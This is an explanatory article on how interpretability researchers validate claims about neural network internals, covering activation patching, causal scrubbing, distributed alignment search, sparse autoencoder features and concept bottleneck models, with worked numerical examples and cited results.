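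*PLOT* also uses patching to find candidate components. This is otherwise hard because the number of possible groups of neurons is "astronomically large", as the Stanford AI Lab puts it. The method patches each candidate on the same set of input pairs, records how the output changes, and looks for candidates whose effects match the hypothesis's predictions. It then uses a second set of pairs to choose how many neurons to include and how strongly to patch them, and a third to compute the final score. In the equality task, the second step compared 3,072 settings per run, so the final score needs fresh pairs, as it does when researchers select components by ablation.

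### Cause and isolation

An earlier benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), applied the same division to facts. It tested whether methods could find the part of an activation that carries one attribute of an entity but not the others. The tests covered cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and used Llama2-7B, an open Meta model that is now several generations old.

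For example, the base might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source a sentence about Tokyo. If the patched component carries the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". With the same patch, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Each attribute gets two scores:

cause = share of patches after which the answer about this attribute becomes the source's

isolation = share of patches after which answers about other attributes stay the base's

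The overall score is the average of the two. The following results are for cities that were not in the methods' training data. The two searches look for groups of directions, as the next section explains.

| Method and attribute | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that rewards only cause, country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Search that rewards both, country | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |
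| Sparse autoencoder, language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 48.4% |

The first search found a component that usually changed the country but also changed most other facts about the city. Also rewarding the search for leaving those other facts unchanged made the component much more specific but somewhat weakened its effect on the country. The sparse autoencoder's component for language left other facts unchanged mainly because it had almost no effect.

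Averaging the two scores hides this last problem. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of the benchmark's prompts correctly without any patch, so a patch that did nothing would score about 95% on isolation, near zero on cause and nearly 50% on average. Across all five kinds of entity, sparse autoencoders averaged 48.6% on unseen entities, and swapping the entire activation averaged 40.5%. The best method, the search that rewards both cause and isolation, did only modestly better than a patch that did nothing, averaging 60.1% on unseen entities and 65.6% on familiar entities in new prompts.

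A low score may reflect the test setup or the model rather than a failure of the method. Huang and colleagues patched only the last token of an entity's name, so the model could still get the old fact from activations they left unchanged. They also found that all five methods trained with labels had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. They suggest that the model may not represent such attributes separately.

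A country nearly always determines its continent. If a model computes the continent from the country, changing France to Japan should also change Europe to Asia, and a perfect "country" component would lose points on isolation for this. As with the edits discussed earlier, the researcher has to decide beforehand which consequences belong to the concept.

### Testing a whole explanation

The tests so far change one component at a time. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a complete account of how a network produces some behaviour, including which parts matter and what each represents. Researchers simultaneously make every activation swap that should be harmless if the account is true, then measure how well the network still performs.

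In one of its examples, the input contains three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D is active if either check succeeds. Part C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), one may then replace A's activation with the one it had on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C can take its activation from any input at all. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted input for each part and then for everything that feeds into it. The score is

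recovered = (scrubbed − shuffled) / (original − shuffled)

where each term is an average loss, a measure of error, and "shuffled" is the loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned to the wrong inputs.

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to the account being tested, three attention heads supply the important information. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding an explanation of how the first two heads get their information gave a recovery of 88%, and adding one for the third head gave 84%. With both explanations included, the network combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and recovery fell to 72%. Even 72% overstates how well the account holds up, because 0% is set by the loss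 of a confident network with shuffled answers, which is very high. At 72%, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, while always giving the same well-chosen probability would have a loss of 0.57.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model repeat a pattern. If "A B" has appeared before, they raise the probability of "B" after the next "A". The standard account recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along additional paths raised this to 86%. An account that permits fewer replacements would be expected to recover somewhat more, and one that permitted none would recover 100% without explaining anything. A recovery score is therefore informative only if we also know how specific the account is.

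Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that it makes explanations look bad because "they actually are unimpressive". He doubts that researchers can produce faithful explanations of any network beyond toy size, and would rather judge interpretability methods by their usefulness on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

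A false account can also get a high score. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing will not detect when an account confuses two highly correlated features. Suppose half of all pictures contain a dog, and grass appears in 90% of the dog pictures and 10% of the others. A network answers "dog" whenever its grass neuron is active, so it is right 90% of the time. If the account labels this neuron "dog", scrubbing replaces its activation on each dog picture with the one from a random dog picture, and does the same among pictures without dogs. The new activations still give the right answer 90% of the time, so accuracy is unchanged and the false label gets a recovery of 100%.

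The individual answers do change in 18% of pictures (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but as many become right as become wrong. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) call this cancellation in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. In one of their examples, a program adds up a list of digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so its average error is 2. Testing the false account that the final number doesn't matter means replacing that number at random. This reduces the error to 0 in a quarter of cases, raises it to 4 in another quarter and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the false account recovers 100%. Cancellation can only happen if the program makes mistakes, because otherwise no replacement could improve its answers.

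Scheurer and colleagues also found that scrubbing often works. For a program that added four digits in a certain order, explanations that got the order more wrong generally had a higher loss. But scrubbing can't distinguish explanations that always give the same result on the test data. For whole numbers from 1 to 9, "1/x is less than 1/y" is true exactly when "x is greater than y" is, so either description passes. They differ on other inputs, such as x = −1 and y = 2, where only the first is true.

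They recommend checking the loss on individual inputs as well as the average. A reply to their post defends the average, because an explanation of why a network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce random noise in the network's answers. Another option is to look for the most damaging replacement the account permits, instead of choosing one at random. For the grass neuron, that means giving every dog picture the activation from a dog on sand, and every picture without a dog the activation from an empty lawn. Accuracy then falls from 90% to zero. If the neuron really detected dogs, accuracy wouldn't change, because its activation would be the same for dogs on sand and dogs on grass.

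## Testing a direction or subspace

A concept may be spread over many neurons that also help represent other things. In that case, neither a single neuron nor a whole layer is the right thing to swap, so researchers test a direction in activation space, or a subspace made up of several directions.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how testing neurons one at a time can miss a concept. Their example is a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

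h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose someone claims that h₁ stores x₁. Copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should then produce "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers "false".

The hidden layer does hold x₁, although the claim about h₁ is wrong. The two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first coordinate produces the predicted answer on every pair.

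### Learning what to swap

Let v be a direction of length 1, and let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and the source. Patching along v gives

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b)v

where v · h is the activation's value along v. The base takes the source's value along this direction and keeps its own values in all directions at right angles to it. For a subspace, the formula becomes

h′ = Πh_s + (I − Π)h_b

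where Π keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and I − Π keeps the rest.

Nobody can try every direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns one instead:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a number of dimensions k, and a hypothesis that predicts the answer for each pair of base and source.
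2. A rotation matrix R converts both activations to new coordinates.
3. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base. The inverse of R converts the result back, and the run continues.
4. The training procedure compares the output with the predicted answer, adjusts R to reduce the error, and repeats the process on more pairs.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the rotation changes.

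Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on the equality task from the last section. Swapping the best subspaces for W = X and Y = Z gave an IIA of 100%. Swapping the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search gave only 60%. These scores were measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

A subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. In another experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implied the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a further search inside this subspace found a part that held the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 98%. The layer was storing the two words, and the relation between them could be worked out from their identities. The same check on the equality network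 scored about 51%, close to chance, so that network's subspace did seem to represent equality itself.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the answers a hypothesis predicts, not how it reaches them. With their method, a researcher therefore specifies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the model's answer. For a multiple-choice question, the list could be the option letters, and the rule could be that after the swap, the model should answer the base question with the option in the same position as the source's answer. They use only linear maps, like the ones above, because a successful match is weaker evidence when the map is non-linear.

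Learning the direction also creates the risk that, in a large enough space, the search will find one that gives the predicted output by accident. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input.

### How a dormant direction can pass

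*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can also pass a swap test by activating a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on pictures with a dog and (−1, 0) on all others. The first number tracks dogs but is causally disconnected, meaning that nothing later in the network depends on it. The second number is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would raise the score for "dog" if it were positive. The network recognises dogs through some other component.

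Suppose a researcher patches from a dog picture into a picture without a dog, along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The new activation is

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The dormant number is now 1, and the score for "dog" rises. Swapping the source and base gives (0, −1), which lowers the score. The direction therefore behaves as a "dog" direction should. The table compares the first patch with others from the same source into the same base, assuming the component adds its second number to the score.

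| What the researcher patches | New activation | Amount added to the score |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The successful direction combines a number that differs between the pictures with one that can affect the output. A search for large effects tends to find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, weighting the two numbers equally produces the largest effect.

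The MLP blocks of a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block computes 3,072 neuron activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect what the block adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every MLP layer between the component that writes a concept and the one that reads it. When they replaced one MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with a strong effect.

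### Tracking names and recalling facts

Their main example uses sentences like the earlier one about Ann and Tom, in which GPT-2 small must give the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

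Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then split each direction into two parts,

v = v_connected + v_disconnected

where the later computation ignores the disconnected part, and patched along each part separately. For the MLP, the block's own weights determine the split. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there they counted as connected whatever the three main name-copying heads could read.

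The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name, and how often the model then chose the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| What they patched | MLP: lead reduced by | MLP: wrong name chosen | Residual stream: lead reduced by | Residual stream: wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
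| Connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results closely matched the two-number example. Most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, although that part did nothing alone, and swapping the whole activation slightly increased the right name's lead. The two parts had similar lengths, 0.75 and 0.65. The test sentences used different names, objects and places from the training sentences, so the search had not just memorised its training data.

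The residual-stream direction succeeds, since its connected part retains most of the effect and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. Makelov and colleagues also calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Its similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the learned direction. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything the model computes at that position passes through it, so no computation can bypass the patch.

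The second case involved recalling facts. For pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL that changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The change disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the MLP's whole activation had a negligible effect.

This may explain why earlier research found that ROME edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact being changed. ROME changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit acts much like an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention had almost no effect once they removed the disconnected part of the direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

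### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a correct direction can also have a disconnected part. Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used, which copies its input x to its output y:

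h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries the input, and patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives the expected output, 5. But the connected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the way from 1 to 5, so the check would reject the neuron that the network actually uses.

The result depends on whether one first rescales the connected part to length 1. If one does, patching along it gives the full 5. The same is true of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so splitting the directions can't distinguish them here. The check is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, where the model's normal route lies outside the component.

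Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. They regard an IIA of about 4% in the MLP as finding nothing, since successful uses of DAS reach scores such as 85%. Changes in the right name's lead over the wrong one can also be misleading. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the answer stays the same. In GPT-2, however, the lead averaged 3.5 logits, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects similar to that of the MLP direction could together reverse the answer. The effect is substantial, but a researcher who required a high IIA would still have rejected the direction.

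Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair and would probably not work for other facts. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) conclude that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

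Both groups accept that a patch can work through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs. This counts against the claim that a network uses a direction to detect dogs, but not against the claim that a researcher can change the answer by intervening on that direction.

Wu and colleagues found a direction for the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP. In the same layer, searching the attention heads one at a time gave 0%, and searching the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. Searching the combined output of all the heads gave about 48%, so testing only individual heads would have missed the signal.

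After learning a direction, a researcher should patch its connected and disconnected parts separately and compare both with a patch of the whole component. It also helps to check whether natural activations differ along the connected part, and whether other components write to the direction and read from it.

Conflict pairs are still necessary, because a direction can combine a concept that the network uses with a proxy that it ignores. Suppose an activation holds one number for dogs and one for grass, each 1 or −1, and the network uses only the dog number. If every base shows an empty street and every source shows a dog on a lawn, patching along (1, 0) raises the dog number from −1 to 1. Patching along roughly (0.92, 0.38) raises it to 1.4, so a search for the largest effect will rank this mixture above (1, 0). If the source is an empty lawn, the dog number should stay at −1, but patching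 along the mixture raises it to −0.3. Including such pairs in the training data would penalise the mixture.

### Activations that no input produces

In the two-number example, the patched activation (0, 1) is off-distribution because no input produces it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary patches often produce off-distribution activations.

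Suppose the activations for dog pictures fill a disc of radius r around the point c. One picture has the activation c + (r, 0), and another has c + (0, r). Both lie on the edge of the disc. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% farther out than any natural dog picture, even though both activations came from dogs. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem, because each coordinate can vary independently inside it.

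Grant and colleagues compared natural activations in language models with activations altered by three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a subspace found with DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

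Such a difference can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and a displacement d satisfies Wd = 0, then

W(h + d) = Wh

and the layer's output is unchanged. A shift can also be harmless if the network uses only the sign of a value and the sign stays the same. But whether it is harmless depends on the claim. A displacement that leaves the final answer unchanged may still alter intermediate steps, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

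In a harmful case, the intervention gives the expected answer through a route that no natural input uses. One example from Grant and colleagues includes a unit with the output

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer A. Adding it to the second class B activation also makes the network answer A, but through a different unit, which some class A inputs normally activate. Both interventions count as successes, although only the second uses a route found in normal runs.

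An off-distribution activation may also cause problems only in certain contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context value to this network, it classified the first patched input as A if the value was below 0.75 and as C, an unrelated class, if it was higher. A natural input would need a value of at least 1 to produce C. A researcher who tested only low values would have thought the intervention was safe. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from the natural ones and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

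They also propose training DAS to keep the patched activation ĥ close to natural ones. The target, h_CL, is the average of natural activations from inputs with the concept values that ĥ should have after the swap. The added term is called the counterfactual latent loss:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

L_total = L_DAS + εL_CL

The squared term penalises distance from the target, and the cosine term rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The number ε sets how much these two terms count relative to producing the predicted answer.

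In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues then tested a modified version of the loss on artificial activations with ten classes, applying it only to the directions that carried the concepts. Training with this loss alone lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The IIA was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

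A smaller distance lowers the risk of activating an unused route but doesn't eliminate it. The method also needs natural examples with the right combination of values. The language-model dataset contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues generated more. If a concept and its proxy never occur separately, there may be no natural activation to use as a target.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

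DAS looks for a concept that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions without being told which concepts to look for. It converts an activation h into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and each feature j has a strength f_j and a direction d_j. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few active features. The encoder computes f_j, which determines when the feature is active, and the decoder stores d_j, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature can therefore have the right direction for a concept but fail to detect that concept.

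*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this in a toy network that compressed 32 known features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. It compared a good autoencoder, which allowed 4 active features at a time, with a deliberately poor one that allowed 13. A true feature counted as recovered if the similarity between its direction and the nearest learned direction was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. The paper then presented each true feature alone, across 500 samples, and checked whether the matching learned feature was ever active.

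| | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the match was never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median effect on the intended output when ablated, relative to other outputs | 134 times | 68 times |

Most recovered features therefore passed, but the five that failed were all close matches, with similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998. The abstract gives a much higher failure rate of 77%, which comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder. In that run, 17 of the 22 nearest matches failed, but the 22 were counted whether or not they were close enough to qualify as recovered. The text identifies only one of the 17 as having met the 0.90 threshold.

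The two failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the toy network represented some pairs of features with opposite directions. The autoencoder learned a single direction for both features in a pair, but its feature strengths cannot be negative, so that direction could represent only one of them. One learned feature was active every time true feature 1 appeared and never when its opposite, true feature 8, appeared. Its direction matched true feature 8 with a similarity of 0.9997 only because the measure ignored the sign.

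Although the learned feature was useless for detecting the opposite of its concept, it could still be used to produce that opposite. In five pairs of opposite concepts, setting the feature to a value of the appropriate sign changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as other outputs, but ablating it had no effect.

The audit also examined a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a close match, and one of those matches was never active, which left too few to estimate a failure rate. A few learned directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so being the nearest match is weak evidence for labeling a direction with that concept.

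### Steering one concept at a time

Steering means adding a direction to a network's activations, or setting a feature to a chosen strength, to push the output towards a concept. A test of whether a feature controls that concept independently must also measure how steering affects other concepts, as with the isolation scores in the last section.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built such a test from generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using more than 380,000 sentences. They could also vary how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

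When Mueller and colleagues steered the top feature for each concept, other concepts often changed too. Observational measures had suggested that steering a feature would change only its own concept, because most features were informative about only one. Each concept was usually spread over several features, though, and a probe generally needed about ten to reach its best performance.

The steered features hardly interacted with each other, but this does not show that they were independent, because a feature can affect another feature's concept without any interaction. In an invented example, steering a "past tense" feature raises the score for past tense by 0.5 and the score for positive sentiment by 0.2, while steering a "positive sentiment" feature raises the sentiment score by 0.6. If steering both raises the sentiment score by 0.8, the effects add up and there is no interaction, even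 though the "past tense" feature changes sentiment as well as tense.

A feature can be active only for one concept and still affect several when forced on, because its activity depends on the encoder while its effects depend on how later layers respond to its direction. Muratore and Mathis treat finding a variable and controlling it as separate abilities. When they trained a subspace for both, intervening on it produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases, without activations from a source prompt. This is strong evidence that the subspace can control the answer, but swapping its activations between natural inputs is still the test of whether it represents the named variable in ordinary runs.

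## Overwriting named concepts in concept bottleneck models

In an ordinary network, a researcher has to search for the neuron or direction that carries a concept. A concept bottleneck model avoids the search because its builders decide in advance where each concept goes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted standard image networks by resizing one layer so that it had exactly one neuron, or slot, per concept. The model then works in two steps:

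ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns the picture x into slot values ĉ, and the predictor f computes the answer ŷ from those values alone.

One of the two tasks was to name the species in photographs of birds. The dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The model had 112 slots for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and it predicted these attributes with about 97% accuracy.

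How f learns matters a great deal. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's output only once the model is in use. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from the slot values g produces. In joint training, f and g learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final answer.

### Correcting a wing colour

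A male scarlet tanager is red with black wings, and a male summer tanager is red all over. Suppose a model scores the two species as follows (the numbers are invented):

scarlet = 2 × red belly + 3 × black wings

summer = 2 × red belly + 3 × red wings

In a badly lit photograph of a scarlet tanager, the encoder mistakes the bird's black wings for red. A birdwatcher notices and overwrites both wing-color slots, turning "red" off and "black" on, because turning on "black" alone would describe the wings as both red and black.

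| | Red belly | Black wings | Red wings | Scarlet score | Summer score | Probability of scarlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 14% |
| After | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 95% |

Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models substantially more accurate. This looked like evidence that each slot represents the concept it is named after, because if f had been using the "black wings" slot for something else, inserting the true wing colour should have made its predictions worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) still treats a model's response to corrections as a practical test of whether it uses concepts as experts do.

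A correction discards the value that the encoder g produced, so it tests only what the classifier f does with the corrected value. Suppose g fills the "black wings" slot by checking for forest in the background. The correction replaces that value with the true wing colour, and f names the right species. The problem is extreme with independent training, where f learns from true labels. Correcting every slot then gives the same final accuracy whichever encoder filled the slots, even one that filled them at random, so corrections appear to help more when the encoder is worse. Swapping slot values between two photographs would avoid this, because both values would come from g.

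### What else a slot can hold

Even an accurate slot can hold more information than its concept. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of crows, cormorants and egrets, and the "black wings" slot is 0.95 for every crow, 0.75 for every cormorant and 0.05 for every egret. Crows and cormorants have black wings and egrets have white ones, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the slot classifies wing colour correctly every time. But f can also use the slot's exact value to identify the species, although wing colour alone cannot distinguish a crow from a cormorant.

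This surplus is called leakage, and it can cause a correct concept value to produce a wrong prediction. For example, if a user confirms that a cormorant's wings are black by overwriting 0.75 with 1, the new value is closest to the value for a crow, so f changes its correct prediction to a wrong one.

Leakage can concern the task or another concept. With I for mutual information, as before, slot i leaks information about the task y if

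I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

and about another concept j if

I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

where c stands for the true concept values. In the example, the slot carries 1.585 bits about the species and the true wing colour carries 0.918, so about two-thirds of a bit has leaked. The slot also reveals whether the bird has a hooked bill, which in this collection only cormorants do. It carries 0.918 bits about the bill where the true wing colour carries 0.252, again a surplus of about two-thirds of a bit.

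Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. They divide by the entropy H, which measures how uncertain a quantity is to begin with:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is 0.42 for the "black wings" slot. Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares two slots with each other, rather than one slot with another concept's true value.

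*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the information all the slots together give about the answer once every true concept is known. Both approaches give two-thirds of a bit if "black wings" is the only concept on the list, but they disagree if "hooked bill" is on it too. The true concepts then identify all three species, so I(y; ĉ | c) falls to zero, although the "black wings" slot still reveals the bill. A zero therefore doesn't show that each slot encodes only its own concept.

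Real models leak in a similar way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that classified digits as odd or even using slots for "4" and "5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always absent, so their true values were useless for predicting the answer, but the soft slot values still helped. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) built datasets whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Models with soft slots were still highly accurate, but rounding the slots to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

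*Promises and Pitfalls* also warns that rounding does not completely solve the problem. If an encoder always gets the wing colour of one species wrong, and f learns from the encoder's rounded output, the mistake helps f identify the species.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed leakage by training models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using a single concept at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, the true value gave a root-mean-square error of 0.80 on the grading scale, while the jointly trained slot gave 0.44. The slot could only do better than the true value by also holding other information. It did almost as well as a joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. The independently trained model had an error of 0.79, close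 to that of the true value.

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to such problems. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined bottleneck models that learned their concepts from the output of vision-language models instead of human labels. Concept accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated across three datasets. To measure leakage, they took the concepts least related to the answer and trained one classifier on the true values and another on the slot values. If the classifier trained on the slot values performs better, the slots must contain information about the answer that the true values do not.

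### Right answers from the wrong part of the bird

A slot without leakage can also detect a proxy instead of its named concept. If forehead and crown are nearly always the same colour, a "blue forehead" slot that responds only to the crown will be accurate and hold little extra information.

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for such slots with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen number in the network. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that maps for several different concepts often highlighted the bird's eye. Any one of these maps might look reassuring, and the problem is visible only when they are compared. However, saliency maps are unreliable,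 and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing ones are poorly suited to bottleneck models.

Editing the input gives firmer evidence. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher erased the bill from a photograph of a bird. A model trained on CUB still predicted attributes of the bill with high confidence. When they erased the whole head, it still predicted two of them with high confidence. This is only one picture, but the result is unsurprising given how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having them. A bird whose bill is out of sight therefore still has labels for its bill, so training rewards an encoder for inferring those labels from the rest of the bird.

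For pairs of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on test pictures that had both concepts or neither with accuracy on pictures that had exactly one. The pictures with exactly one are the informative ones because they separate the two concepts. If a slot follows its own concept, its accuracy should be similar in both groups. In CUB, the more strongly two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the slots were on pictures with only one of them.

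They repeated the test on GTSRB, a set of about 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs, for which they defined 43 concepts such as colours, shapes and digits. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs of concepts had enough pictures to test, because many concepts appear on only one sign, such as the octagon on the stop sign. Of those 18 pairs, the digits 1 and 2 were the most correlated, at 0.64. Erasing the 1 barely changed either slot, but erasing the 2 changed both, so the "1" slot was apparently responding to the 2.

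Yet the accuracy test had given the opposite result. The "1" slot did about equally well in both groups of pictures, while the "2" slot did worse when only one digit was present. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that other correlated features were involved, and comparing two concepts cannot detect reliance on a third. Results also varied widely between training runs, and in some neither digit seemed to matter.

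Heidemann and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on computer-drawn scenes. Each picture contained two to four shapes of six possible kinds, and they controlled how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They tested the models on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. The torus slot stayed accurate at every correlation level. The icosphere slot became less accurate once the correlation reached about 0.9, or a lower level when training data were scarce, and its accuracy was 43.1% at a correlation of 1.

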